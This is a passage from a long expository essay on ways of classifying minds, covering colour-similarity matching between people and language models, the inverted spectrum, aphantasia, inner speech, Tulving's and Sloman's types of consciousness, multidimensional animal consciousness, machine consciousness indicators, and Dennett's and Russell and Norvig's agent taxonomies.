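| Expected by chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Within each group, most mistakes confused a colour with a close neighbour. Between the groups, the matching almost completely failed. An ordinary comparison that kept the labels would have hidden much of this difference, because in one typical example the two groups' distances still correlated at 0.66. The researchers think the merging of reds and greens prevented the match.

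But the 3.8% figure doesn't measure how different the groups' experiences are. In simulations by the same researchers, pairs of maps whose distances correlated at about 0.7 matched anywhere from almost perfectly to no better than chance. Maps that are similar overall can therefore match poorly because of a local difference.

Pooling also hides differences between individuals. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that a reliable map of one person's colours would require more than 4,000 judgements from that person. In *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, Zimnicki and Rogers made individual maps with a smaller set of 58 colours by asking participants to compare three at a time. Each participant's map predicted answers that the researchers had not used to make it. Two groups could match well on average even if some of their members saw the relations between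 colours differently.

Knowledge of colours can also affect the answers. Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper found in 1992 that red-green colour-blind people judged the similarity of colour names much as typical observers did, though they judged the colours themselves differently. The colour-blind people had evidently learned from others how colours are related.

A language model, which learns from huge amounts of text, can learn these relations too. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, asked two models from OpenAI to rate the same colours, giving each colour as a written code. They averaged the answers from five rounds and matched the results with the map of the typical observers:

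| Compared with typical observers | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.8% |
| Colour-blind people | 7.5% |
| RGB, a standard colour-coding system | 5.4% |
| LAB, a standard model of colour difference | 4.3% |
| Expected by chance | 1.1% |

These figures come from the average answers of whole groups, which are less noisy than the answers of 128 people, so GPT-4's 91.4% does not mean it matched humans better than they matched one another. It did match typical observers far better than colour-blind people did. Yet colour-blind people have visual experience, and the researchers do not claim that GPT-4 has any. They regard a matching structure as necessary, but not sufficient, for two subjects to have the same experiences.

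### The inverted spectrum

John Locke suggested in the seventeenth century that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. In the modern version, tomatoes look to one woman the way grass looks to another, and vice versa. Both learned to call tomatoes "red", so they never disagree. In *How to think about mental qualities* (2010), Rosenthal explains why this difference seems impossible to detect. Outsiders would find no difference between the women, and each has direct access only to her own experiences.

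The four-colour example shows when an inversion would be undetectable. For the typical observer, swapping red and green leaves every distance unchanged, because red and green are still 6 apart and both are still 5 from yellow and from blue. Two people could therefore differ by exactly this swap and give identical answers. Swapping yellow and blue, or making both swaps, also leaves the distances unchanged, so four of the 24 possible matchings have a mismatch of zero, counting the one with no swap.

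The result changes if the map is less regular. Suppose both observers see red and blue as 7 apart instead of 5. Swapping red and green would now put red 5 from blue and green 7 from it, and the mismatch would be (7 − 5)² + (5 − 7)² = 8. The only matching with a mismatch of zero now pairs red with red.

In *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, Xu and Kanan (2026) prove that if some rearrangement of the colours leaves all the distances between them unchanged, those distances cannot distinguish the correct matching from the rearranged one, however much data researchers collect or however long the computer searches. In a simplified model of colour, nine evenly spaced hues form a perfect ring that can turn by one place without changing any distance. In their simulation of such a ring, searching sixty-four times as hard barely reduced the errors. But when people judged nine such hues, their judgments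 formed an uneven ring, and with enough searching the computer recovered the correct matching every time.

Human colour space therefore seems too irregular for a simple swap to go unnoticed. Young and colleagues hold that the quality space of every known sense is asymmetric. Even shades of grey can't be reversed unnoticed, because people see the lightest shade in a scene as white. On this basis they rule out undetectable inversion altogether.

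The asymmetry does not fully support their conclusion. If the map is irregular, the same qualities could not swap places undetected, but a second person might have entirely different qualities, related to one another exactly as ours are. Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, makes a similar objection to the matching studies. If one person sees red differently from another, she may see every other colour differently too, and the relations between her colours could then stay the same.

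Structuralists reply that a quality is just its place among other qualities, so if two maps match completely, no difference in feeling remains. *Qualities, subjectivity and spatial extension* supports part of this view with an imaginary creature that only ever experiences a single flash of light. The creature would have nothing to compare the flash to, so it would not experience the flash as having any particular colour.

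This makes it plausible that colours depend on contrast, but doesn't prove that contrast is all there is to them, since the flash would presumably still look like something. Structuralists also have to explain how the senses differ. Brightness and loudness can each be ordered from less to more, yet a brighter light doesn't feel like a louder sound. Structuralists can answer that both orderings belong to a larger map that includes comparisons between sights and sounds. Kawakita and colleagues suggest collecting such comparisons, on the principle that more relations characterise an experience more uniquely.

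A critic may also ask what would happen if a woman's colours changed overnight. She would notice that grass looked wrong, so the feel of the colours themselves seems to have changed. But she would notice because the grass no longer matched the grass she remembered, and that is a change in relations too. If her memories changed along with her colours, she would notice nothing, and the two sides would disagree about whether anything had changed.

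Brain measurements have not resolved the disagreement. Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* reports an experiment in which Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels recorded brain activity in 15 people looking at reds, greens and yellows. Responses were so similar across brains that the researchers could predict which colour a person was seeing from her brain activity. Bartels said the results could not show how it feels to see red. They still make an actual inversion less likely, since it would be odd for similar brains to produce very different feelings. But people can think an inversion is possible without thinking it ever happens.

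We can sort observers by the structure of their colour experience without settling whether that structure fully determines how colours feel. Only structuralists, who think it does, can treat this classification as complete.

### People without mental images

Minds also differ in what they can experience through imagination. Aphantasia is the absence, or near absence, of voluntary mental images. People with aphantasia know what a horse looks like and can describe one, but say they see nothing when they try to picture it.

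The main questionnaire on mental imagery asks people to imagine 16 things and rate how vivid each is from 1 to 5, for a total between 16 and 80. In *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia*, people with aphantasia scored 16.6 on average, and people without it scored 62.9. But two people with equally faint images might rate them differently, for example because one has a looser idea of what counts as "seeing".

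Psychologists therefore use a test based on binocular rivalry, which doesn't require people to rate how vivid their images are. In binocular rivalry, each eye looks at a different picture, and people usually see one picture at a time instead of a mixture. *Unconscious mental imagery* describes a version in which participants are cued by a letter to imagine either green vertical lines or red horizontal ones for six seconds. One eye then sees the green lines while the other sees the red. People who have just imagined one pattern are more likely to see it. *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction* explains that the test was meant to rule out the possibility that people with aphantasia form ordinary images in the visual parts of the brain without being aware of them.

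In the connectivity study, 14 people with aphantasia and a similar number of others took this test. If imagery had no effect, people should see the imagined pattern in half of the trials. The comparison group saw it in 61.3%, and people with aphantasia saw it in 52.6%, which was not significantly above half. With so few participants, the true average for people with aphantasia could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 55%, so they may show a small effect, but probably not one as large as in the comparison group.

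Participants might have reported the imagined pattern just because they were thinking of it. The study included mock trials to check for this, and neither group showed bias in them. *Why indecisive trials matter* mentions another precaution, asking people to detect a faint probe in one of the patterns instead of saying which pattern they see.

*Unconscious mental imagery* also reports that showing a plain yellow light while people imagined the lines weakened the effect in ordinary participants, as expected if the light interfered with a mental image. People with aphantasia showed no effect with or without the light.

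Pupils shrink a little when people imagine something bright, much as they do in real light. *The pupillary light response as a physiological index of aphantasia* reports that, in the general population, people whose pupils reacted more strongly to imagined brightness also showed a larger rivalry effect. The correlation was 0.62 when they imagined one shape and 0.46 when they imagined four. In the same experiments, the pupils of people with aphantasia reacted normally to real light but showed no significant reaction to imagined brightness. Their pupils also widened more when they tried to imagine four shapes than one, which suggests that they were making an effort.

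Skin conductance, which rises when fear makes people sweat, gives similar results. Marcus Wicken, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson found in 2021 that it stayed flat when people with aphantasia read frightening stories in the dark, but rose in other readers. Frightening photographs raised it in both groups, so the people with aphantasia were not generally less fearful.

A difference in how people use words could explain the questionnaire scores, but it would not change the size of their pupils or how much they sweat. Some difference in processing must be involved. It is harder to show that this is a difference in experience. *Why indecisive trials matter* also notes evidence that unconscious imagery affects the rivalry test, so someone could show a normal effect and still experience no images. The average result is easier to interpret for people with aphantasia, who report no images and, as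 a group, show little or none of the effect that either conscious or unconscious imagery should produce. The simplest explanation is that their reports are correct.

Many people with aphantasia say that they see images in dreams. If they do, their brains can produce mental images, but they can't produce them at will. Classifying minds by the experiences they are capable of would then group these people with people who can visualize at will, while classifying minds by what they can experience voluntarily would separate the two groups. People who lack images even in dreams would be in a different class from people who can visualize under either classification.

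### People without inner speech

Some people also report little or no inner speech, the silent voice in which others talk to themselves. *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia* cites research in which people interrupted at random moments reported inner speech about 20% of the time. Individuals can differ widely from this average. Some say they think mainly in pictures, and others say they think without pictures or words.

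Silently repeating words may help people remember them, so people with little inner speech should have worse verbal memory. Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan tested this in 2024 with 46 adults who reported little inner speech and 47 who reported a lot. The first group did worse at remembering words and at judging whether the names of pictured objects rhymed. They did no worse at switching between tasks, although some earlier researchers had linked this ability to inner speech.

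The memory results show that the questionnaire answers reflect more than people's choice of words. But they are weaker evidence about experience than the pupil results are for aphantasia, because people can forget words for many reasons and remember them in many ways. Someone who pictures a written list, for example, can remember it without an inner voice.

*Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* describes a man with a language disorder caused by brain damage who sometimes saw words in his head, as if on a teleprompter, instead of hearing or saying them. His case suggests that the category of inner speech can be blurred, since whether he had it depends on whether it must involve sound. He was also unaware of his language problems, so his reports of his own experience may be unreliable.

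People who report little inner speech may still be able to produce it. A woman who rarely talks to herself, for example, may be able to recite a telephone number silently. If so, she has the capacity for inner speech and belongs in the same class as people who talk to themselves all day.

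## Types and dimensions of consciousness in animals and machines

A man without mental images may have rich inner speech, and a colour-blind woman may have perfect hearing. Anyone who classifies whole minds by their experience has to decide how to treat such differences. Some researchers look for a few types of consciousness and assign each mind to one. Others rate each mind on several features and keep the ratings separate.

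### Tulving's three kinds of consciousness

The psychologist Endel Tulving based his types on memory. Tulving (1985), in *Memory and Consciousness*, pairs three memory systems with three kinds of consciousness:

- Anoetic ("not knowing") consciousness goes with procedural memory, which stores skills and habits. A creature with only this kind is aware of its present situation and nothing else.
- Noetic ("knowing") consciousness goes with semantic memory, which stores facts. It allows a person to think about absent things, such as a city she has never visited.
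- Autonoetic ("self-knowing") consciousness goes with episodic memory, which stores events the person lived through. It allows her to relive her own past and imagine her own future.

Tulving's main case was a man he called N.N., who had lost his episodic memory after a head injury. N.N. still understood clocks and calendars. But when Tulving asked what he had done the day before or would do the next day, he didn't know, and he described his mind as blank both times. He compared thinking about tomorrow to looking for a chair in an empty room. In Tulving's terms, N.N. had noetic consciousness of time without autonoetic consciousness.

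The case is good evidence that a person can know facts about time without being able to relive past events or imagine future ones. It is weaker evidence that a single capacity underlies both abilities, since an injury that damaged two separate capacities would have had the same effect.

Healthy people can show a similar difference. A woman who recognises a word from a list may remember seeing it, or she may just know that it was there. Gardiner (2001), in *Episodic memory and autonoetic consciousness*, treats remembering as a sign of autonoetic consciousness and knowing as a sign of noetic consciousness. Wheeler, Stuss and Tulving (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Episodic Memory*, use brain scans and studies of patients and child development to connect the ability to relive events with the frontal lobes.

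Tulving thought that each kind of consciousness depended on the kinds before it, so his types form nested classes. N.N. fits this order because he lost the last kind and kept the other two. People with semantic dementia fit it less well. They gradually lose word meanings and general knowledge, yet many can still remember recent events in their own lives. These cases make the order less certain but don't refute it, because the patients keep some factual knowledge.

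In *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness*, De Brigard doubts that autonoetic consciousness is a valid category and denies that episodic memory requires it. If psychologists define episodic memory as memory that comes with autonoetic consciousness, and then use episodic memory as their evidence for autonoetic consciousness, their reasoning is circular.

### Sloman's architectures

In *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, Aaron Sloman (2002) classifies minds by how they work rather than by what they remember. He divides the information processing of animals and robots into three layers, which he thinks evolved at different times. An animal may have only the first layer, the first two, or all three.

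| Layer | What it does | Emotions it makes possible | What the creature can be aware of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Responds automatically to triggers | Primary, such as simple fear | Its surroundings and some states of its body |
| Deliberative | Asks "what if" and makes plans | Secondary, such as apprehension and relief | Possible events |
| Meta-management | Monitors and partly controls the other layers | Tertiary, such as grief and humiliation | Its own internal states |

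Grief illustrates why an emotion might require a certain architecture. A grieving widow tries to work, but her thoughts keep returning to her husband. On Sloman's account, she has partly lost control of her attention, which is possible only for a creature that can normally control it. If insects have only the reactive layer, they lack that ability and so can't grieve.

Sloman concludes that many questions about minds are too vague to answer. Asking whether a newborn can feel pain is a little like asking how well a computer without a file system protects its files. He would replace the question with several more precise ones, each about a type of pain that needs a particular architecture. He accepts that a newborn might lack the architecture for anything we would normally call suffering.

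Sloman admits that studying an animal's behaviour and brain will not always reveal which architecture it has. His account of experience is also controversial. He says qualia arise when the third layer has access to the information that perception uses. If qualia require the third layer, then rats, which he thinks may lack it, may have none. Critics can also ask why any arrangement of processing should feel like something. Sloman replies that if we describe in full detail a being whose internal processes work exactly like ours, it no longer makes sense to claim that it lacks experience. Someone who rejects this reply can still use his types, but only to sort minds by how they process information.

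Tulving and Sloman would classify N.N. differently. He could still play chess, according to later reports, which call him K.C. Chess requires considering what might happen next, so N.N. apparently had Sloman's deliberative layer, which makes a creature aware of possible futures. Yet he could not imagine his own future. "Awareness of the future" therefore covers at least two capacities, and a mind can have one without the other.

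### The case against levels of consciousness

Doctors often place patients with brain injuries on a single scale. *Psychedelics as a treatment for disorders of consciousness* describes the usual order, from lowest to highest, as patients in a vegetative state, who wake and sleep but show no sign of awareness, then minimally conscious patients, who show occasional signs, and then patients who have recovered further.

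In 2016 Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued against scales like this one. *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* explains that they deny that one system can be more conscious than another, and prefer to describe a person's overall state, such as wakefulness or sedation, along several dimensions. Some dimensions concern content, meaning the range of experiences the person can have in that state. Others concern function, or what she can use those experiences for, such as speaking or acting on purpose.

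A woman having a vivid dream has a wider range of experiences than a woman under sedation who perceives only fragments of her surroundings, but only the sedated woman can squeeze a doctor's hand when he asks. To rank them on one scale, we would have to decide how much weight to give control over behaviour relative to range of experience, and we can't work that out from the two states themselves.

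The example shows that a single scale leaves something out, but consciousness may still come in degrees. Jonkisz, Wierzchoń and Binder (2017), in *Four-Dimensional Graded Consciousness*, hold that it is both graded and multidimensional. They describe four graded aspects of consciousness (quality, abstractness, complexity and usefulness), each belonging to a different dimension.

A single scale can be useful without being complete. Researchers can stimulate a patient's brain with a magnetic pulse and calculate how complex the response is, and the resulting number helps distinguish conscious patients from unconscious ones. *Psychedelics as a treatment for disorders of consciousness* is sympathetic to critics of a single scale but points out that their alternative is still underspecified. However, *Methodological issues in consciousness research* reports evidence that no single brain mechanism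 accounts for levels of consciousness.

### Five dimensions of animal consciousness

Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, apply the same argument to species. They reason that if human states vary in several ways, the normal states of different species probably vary even more. In their view, it barely makes sense to ask whether a human is more conscious than an octopus. They propose five dimensions:

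- Perceptual richness is how much detail an animal consciously perceives, and it needs a separate rating for each sense. Elephants probably have richer experiences of smell than humans but less detailed visual ones.
- Evaluative richness is how finely an animal's experiences vary in valence. In one experiment, rats could enter a cold chamber to drink sugar water, and they put up with more cold when the water was sweeter. They were apparently weighing pleasure and discomfort against each other.
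- Unity is how far an animal's experiences at one moment belong to a single point of view. Birds lack the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of a mammal's brain. When a pigeon learns something with one eye, whether it can use the lesson with the other eye depends on which part of its visual field was involved.
- Temporality is how far experience is connected over time. Over less than a second, this means seeing a leaf move instead of seeing a series of still leaves. Over longer periods, it includes reliving the past and imagining the future.
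- Selfhood is awareness of oneself as distinct from the world. At its simplest, an animal distinguishes its own movements from events around it. At a higher grade, it can recognise a mark in a mirror as a mark on its own body, as chimpanzees and magpies reportedly can. At the highest, it is aware of itself as the subject of its experiences.

The tests measure what animals can do, so researchers need a reason to think that experience is involved. One reason comes from blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can still use information from it. Monkeys with similar damage also report seeing nothing in the affected area. Birch and colleagues infer that a healthy monkey probably sees consciously what the visual part of its brain processes.

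Another reason comes from a learning task in which a tone sounds and, a second later, a puff of air hits the eye. Humans seem to learn the connection only if they are aware of the tone, the puff and their order, so an animal that learns it may be aware of them too. Birch and colleagues call this some evidence, but not conclusive, because another species might learn the connection unconsciously.

Two dimensions can be correlated and still be distinct. Animals that remember more of their past may also tend to have a stronger sense of self, but we can conceive of an animal with rich memories and no sense that those memories are its own. If all five dimensions rose and fell together in every species, a single scale could replace them with very little loss of information. The case for five dimensions therefore depends on finding animals that are high on one and low on another.

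### Two profiles that cannot be ranked

A scrub jay and a rat may be such a pair. The scores in their consciousness profiles are invented, but some follow conjectures by Birch and colleagues. They suggest that mammals have more unified experience than birds, and they find strong evidence of mental time travel in corvids, the family that includes crows and jays.

| | Scrub jay | Rat |
|---|---|---|
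| Richness of vision | ●●●●○ | ●●○○○ |
| Richness of smell | ●○○○○ | ●●●●● |
| Evaluative richness | ●●●○○ | ●●●○○ |
| Unity | ●●○○○ | ●●●●○ |
| Temporality | ●●●●○ | ●●○○○ |
| Selfhood | ●●○○○ | ●●○○○ |

The jay scores higher on vision and temporality, and the rat scores higher on smell and unity, so neither ranks above the other. (The jay's low score for smell is a guess, since *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports that hardly anyone has studied corvids' sense of smell.)

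Any ranking by total dots depends on how much each row counts. If all rows count equally, the rat leads the jay by 18 to 16. If temporality counts double, they tie at 20, and if it counts triple, the jay leads by 24 to 22.

As with topics of thought, most pairs of minds will be unrankable if there are many independent dimensions. Suppose two minds have random scores on n dimensions, with no ties. The chance that the first beats the second on every dimension is (1/2)ⁿ, and the second has the same chance of beating the first, so the chance that we can rank them is

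2 × (1/2)ⁿ

This is 50% for two dimensions, about 6% for five and about 3% for six. It is higher if the dimensions are correlated.

Splitting a dimension into finer ones can remove a ranking between two minds, but it can't create one unless they were tied. A critic could therefore remove almost any ranking by adding dimensions. For example, mosquitoes find people partly by detecting the carbon dioxide in their breath. If mosquitoes consciously experience detecting this gas, adding a dimension for that experience would stop humans from ranking above them. A failure to rank two minds matters only if the dimensions used to compare them matter. Birch and colleagues say that nobody could list every interesting difference and that the choice of dimensions has to be pragmatic.

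### What scrub jays remember

The jay's high score for temporality comes mainly from experiments on hidden food. Scrub jays bury food and dig it up later. They prefer worms to peanuts, but worms rot. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson used this preference to test whether the birds remember what they hid, where they hid it and how long ago. Each trial had three steps:

1. A jay hid either worms or peanuts in one side of a tray of sand.
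2. After 120 hours, it hid the other food in the other side.
3. Four hours later, it could search both sides.

The worms were either 4 or 124 hours old when the jay began to search. One group of jays had learned in training that worms are rotten after 124 hours. A second group had no chance to learn this because the experimenters had always replaced the old worms with fresh ones. The experimenters removed all the food and changed the sand before the test searches so that smell could not guide the birds.

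Jays that had learned that worms rot searched the worm side first when the worms were 4 hours old and the peanut side first when the worms were 124 hours old. Jays that had never found rotten worms preferred the worm side both times. The first group must have kept some record of where each food was and which they had hidden first.

A correct record of an event is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliving it. N.N. could have solved the same problem with a notebook that said "worms, left side, Monday", although he could not have relived hiding the worms. Most people know where and when they were born without remembering it. Someone can also vividly relive a childhood holiday and be wrong about the year. Clayton and Dickinson were careful to call what they had found "episodic-like" memory.

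The jays may not even have remembered when they hid the food. Memories fade, so a jay could have learned to look for worms when its memory of hiding them was strong and for peanuts when that memory was weak.

Later experiments tested planning. In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues let jays spend mornings in two rooms, only one of which provided breakfast. When the birds unexpectedly had a chance to store food in the evening, they stored more in the room without breakfast. Birch and colleagues think that reinforcement learning, in which animals repeat whatever brought them rewards, cannot fully explain such results. Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis, among others, have criticised the evidence for mental time travel in animals. Even if the jays did plan, that would not show that they imagined waking up hungry, since they could have acted on what they knew about the room.

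Some tests could narrow the gap between information and experience. An animal that remembers whether it saw or smelled something has kept part of how the event seemed at the time, and cuttlefish have passed a test of this kind. Timing might also help. People take about as long to imagine walking across a room as to walk across it, as we would expect if they run through the experience in their heads. If an animal's preparations likewise took longer for longer actions, Birch and colleagues would regard this as strikingly close to human mental time travel.

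Comparing species is also difficult because, as *Experience-Specific Dimensions of Consciousness* points out, animals develop the abilities their lives require. For example, orangutans in dense forest communicate mainly by voice, while chimpanzees use gestures more. Jays specialize in hiding food, so a rat that failed a memory test based on hiding food might still remember other parts of its past.

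### Shanahan's map of possible minds

Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, uses a much simpler map with two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness. It is meant to include aliens and machines. A brick is low on both axes, while cats, octopuses and bees are less human-like but may still be conscious. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), he calls the region with high capacity for consciousness and very low human-likeness the "void of inscrutability" and says that it is empty.

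Shanahan's argument is conceptual rather than empirical. He follows Ludwig Wittgenstein in holding that words like "conscious" get their meaning from what people can observe together. On this view, the word would not apply to a being whose behaviour was so strange that nobody could make sense of it. Nagel would disagree, because he thinks there can be facts about experience that humans cannot grasp.

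People can discuss whether an unfamiliar being is conscious only if they can meet it. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, imagines that astronauts find a featureless white cube on the moon. Scientists work out that the cube is running a simulated world with a creature in it, and engineers find a way to enter that world and interact with the creature. People can then begin to discuss whether the creature is conscious, as divers can after getting to know an octopus, although the interaction doesn't show that it is.

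The map has two weaknesses even on Shanahan's own terms. First, he puts an inscrutable being next to the brick, though "for a different reason", so the same point represents both a thing that lacks consciousness and a thing to which the concept doesn't apply. Second, the map treats capacity for consciousness as a single scale. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) suggests that the aspects of consciousness which occur together in humans could occur separately in machines. For example, a machine might be aware of its surroundings but have no emotions and be unable to suffer. A profile can represent such a machine more accurately than one point on a map.

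In 2024 Shanahan called it foolish to try to plot possible minds on a map like this one, and in 2025 he described the map's purpose as "purely rhetorical".

His view of language models also makes them difficult to place. In 2024 he argued that a chat program isn't a candidate for consciousness because it has no body, so people cannot meet it in a shared world. In 2025 he placed such programs at the very edge of the void. They use language as humans do but are otherwise stranger than bees. He now looks for descriptions with "poetic truth" instead of facts. Anil Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* treats machine consciousness as a factual question that is unsettled because researchers disagree about which conditions are sufficient for consciousness.

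### What a language model's profile would show

Some of Birch and colleagues' dimensions are hard to apply to language models. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, with a separate calculation for each. An operator could pause it for a year between two tokens without changing what it writes next. Shanahan argues that any experience the model had need not be a series of isolated moments, because each calculation also takes in the conversation so far. The pauses therefore don't rule out some awareness of what has just happened, but they aren't evidence for it.

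Unity is even harder to assess in language models. Shanahan describes a model as playing many possible characters at once, since the same conversation could continue in many ways. If there were a subject of experience, it isn't clear whether it would be the model, a single conversation or a single character.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether AI models can notice changes in their own processing. He found the pattern of activity that corresponded to a concept, added it while the model was working on something else, and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models detected and named the concept in about a fifth of trials under the best conditions, and rarely claimed to notice one when he had added nothing. Nothing in the conversation mentioned the concept, so their answers must have depended on their internal states. This is a limited and unreliable form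 of self-monitoring. It is relevant to selfhood, but it is evidence of feeling only if monitoring a state is enough to make that state conscious.

Another method starts from scientific theories of consciousness. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up a list of indicators, each a property that some theory connects with consciousness, and they published further work on the method in 2025. Researchers can check a system for each property without relying on what it says about itself, which is important because models learn from vast amounts of human writing about experience. But the results depend on the quality of the theories, and the method assumes that the right kind of computation could be enough for consciousness. If consciousness requires a living body, a machine could have every indicator without being conscious.

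Global workspace theory, one source of such indicators, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely instead of processing it in one place. Most language models have something similar, because each layer reads from a shared store of information and adds to it. However, many versions of the theory also require a bottleneck, where information competes for limited space. Researchers who agree on exactly how a model is built could therefore still disagree about whether it has a workspace.

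These methods can help describe how a model handles information about itself and its recent past, but they can't yet show whether the model has any experience. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* predicts that people will have to decide how to treat AI systems before they have adequate grounds for deciding.

### Whether dimensions replace classes

Birch and colleagues' dimensions don't remove the boundary between things that have experience and things that don't. A thermostat with the lowest score on every dimension might have almost no experience or none. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* avoids this problem by describing what corvids' experience may be like if they have any, without arguing that they do.

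Whether there are other boundaries depends on how minds are distributed. If they form clusters with gaps between them, we can discover classes instead of choosing them. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) reports Sloman's view that the space of minds has many gaps and is neither a continuum nor a simple division into minds and non-minds. Sloman's layers suggest that such gaps exist because an animal either has some mechanism for considering "what if" questions or has none, even though these mechanisms vary greatly in power. But a gap between living species may exist only because the animals in between died out, and engineers might one day build minds that fill it.

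A classification can also use both classes and dimensions. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* describes consciousness as having both hierarchical levels and parallel components, such as sight and pain. People who lose their sight through brain damage can still feel pain, so sight and pain belong on separate dimensions. But nobody can reflect on an experience without having one, so minds that reflect on their experiences are a subclass of minds that have them. The choice between separate dimensions and nested classes therefore depends on whether one capacity requires the other.

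Lawmakers need boundaries even where nature has none. In 2022 the British Parliament recognised octopuses as sentient, after a review had set out eight criteria and found with high confidence that octopuses met seven. A profile could not settle whether to include them, but it can show which differences a boundary ignores. For example, a law that protected only animals able to recognise themselves in a mirror would be based on selfhood and ignore evaluative richness, the dimension that includes pain.

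## Sorting minds by goals, agency and optimisation

An observer can predict where a scrub jay will store food by assuming it wants to eat the next morning, whether or not the jay imagines being hungry. Classifications based on goals rely on such predictions, so they can group minds without determining what those minds feel.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing, such as a chess program, will do. An engineer taking the physical stance works out how current will flow through the computer's circuits. A programmer taking the design stance reads the code and assumes that it runs as intended. An opponent taking the intentional stance assumes that the program wants to win and knows the rules, and then looks for its best move. The opponent knows the least about the machine, but may be the only one of the three who can predict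 the move before it is played.

In an essay of 1981, Dennett set out the procedure in four steps:

1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants in the light of those beliefs.

Dennett used the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour people can explain or predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it (Ward, 2025, *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*). People, dogs and chess programs qualify, and Dennett was willing to include thermostats, which he credited with one desire and a few beliefs about temperature.

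Experience plays no part in the definition. Dennett thought that to have beliefs and goals is to behave in ways that the intentional stance reliably predicts, and he doubted that experience was anything beyond what a system does. In *Kinds of Minds* (1996) he asks what sentience adds to sensitivity, and suggests that there may be no extra ingredient, only degrees of sensitivity. Someone who disagrees can still use the stance, since its predictions don't depend on Dennett's view of experience.

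Ward uses the stance to define agency in AI systems. He gives two conditions, which he regards as essentially equivalent: it is useful to describe the system in terms of beliefs and goals, and the system adapts robustly to achieve coherent goals in a range of general environments. Chess programs suggest that a system can meet the first condition without meeting the second. It is very useful to suppose that a chess program wants to win, but the program can do nothing outside chess.

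### Dennett's four kinds of creature

Dennett also sorted creatures by how they select their behaviour. He named the classes after the biologist Charles Darwin, the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who studied learning by reward, the philosopher Karl Popper and the psychologist Richard Gregory. Suppose a poisonous berry starts to grow where each kind of creature lives:

| Creature | What selects its behaviour | How it comes to avoid the berry |
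|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Natural selection among inherited behaviours | Those born to eat it die, and those born to avoid it have offspring |
| Skinnerian | Reward and punishment | It nibbles one, falls ill and stops eating them |
| Popperian | A trial run in an inner model of the world | It predicts that the berry will make it ill and never tries one |
| Gregorian | Inner models improved by tools from its culture, especially words | Somebody tells it that the berry is poisonous |

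Dennett presents the classes as nested, each a subset of the one before, which may be true of animals. But a chess program that looks ahead and never learns from its games is Popperian without being Skinnerian, so for machines it is better to treat looking ahead and learning from reward as separate dimensions.

None of the four descriptions mentions experience. Illness only has to make a Skinnerian creature less likely to eat the berry again, which could happen with or without a feeling of nausea. Dennett wanted to explain how evolution produced better ways of deciding what to do next, and for that he needed only the mechanisms of selection.

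### Russell and Norvig's five kinds of agent

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence sorts agents by how they choose their actions. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, summarise the scheme:

- A simple reflex agent responds to its present input by fixed rules. A thermostat is a standard example.
- A model-based reflex agent also keeps a simple internal model. A robot vacuum cleaner may keep track of where it has already been.
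- A goal-based agent uses its model to look for an action that achieves some aim. A robot taxi compares routes until it finds one that arrives on time.
- A utility-based agent gives each possible outcome a score, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest expected score.
- A learning agent improves its way of choosing as it finds out what works.

If three routes would all get a passenger to the airport on time, the goal-based taxi takes the first it finds, even if another is cheaper and more comfortable. The utility-based taxi compares the cost and comfort of all three.

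The difference is greater when no route is certain to arrive on time. Suppose a toll road offers a 95% chance for a fare of $40, and an ordinary road offers an 80% chance for $15. A taxi that looks only for a route guaranteed to achieve the goal finds none. The utility-based taxi calculates

expected utility = (chance of arriving on time × value of arriving on time) − fare

If arriving on time is worth 100 points to a passenger and each dollar spent subtracts one point, the toll road scores 95 − 40 = 55 and the ordinary road scores 80 − 15 = 65, so the taxi takes the ordinary road. If arriving on time is worth 500 points to another passenger, the toll road scores 435 and the ordinary road scores 385, so the taxi takes the toll road. Both passengers want to catch their flights, so a list of their goals would not distinguish them.

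A typical chess program is utility-based because its scores for positions serve as utilities. Adlam and colleagues concede that people seldom calculate so precisely, and Worley has objected to describing minds by utility functions.

Russell and Norvig's scheme makes no use of experience. An agent's "percepts" are just the inputs from its sensors. This suits a textbook on building programs, because a designer can choose a program's sensors, model and utilities, but nobody knows which design choices would give it feelings. Adlam and colleagues have a stricter concept of agency, in which an agent must be able to model the world, use that model to evaluate possible actions, and reliably carry out the best one. They cite experiments in which people felt most in control when their options led to different outcomes. They treat this feeling as evidence that comparing outcomes is central to human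 agency, but they don't require an agent to feel it.

### Yudkowsky's space of possible minds

Yampolskiy quotes a much larger-scale map of minds by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. All humans fit in a tiny circle inside a slightly larger one for living things, and the rest of the map contains minds in general. The map lies within a still larger space of optimisation processes. That space also includes natural selection, which produces complex organisms without having a mind.

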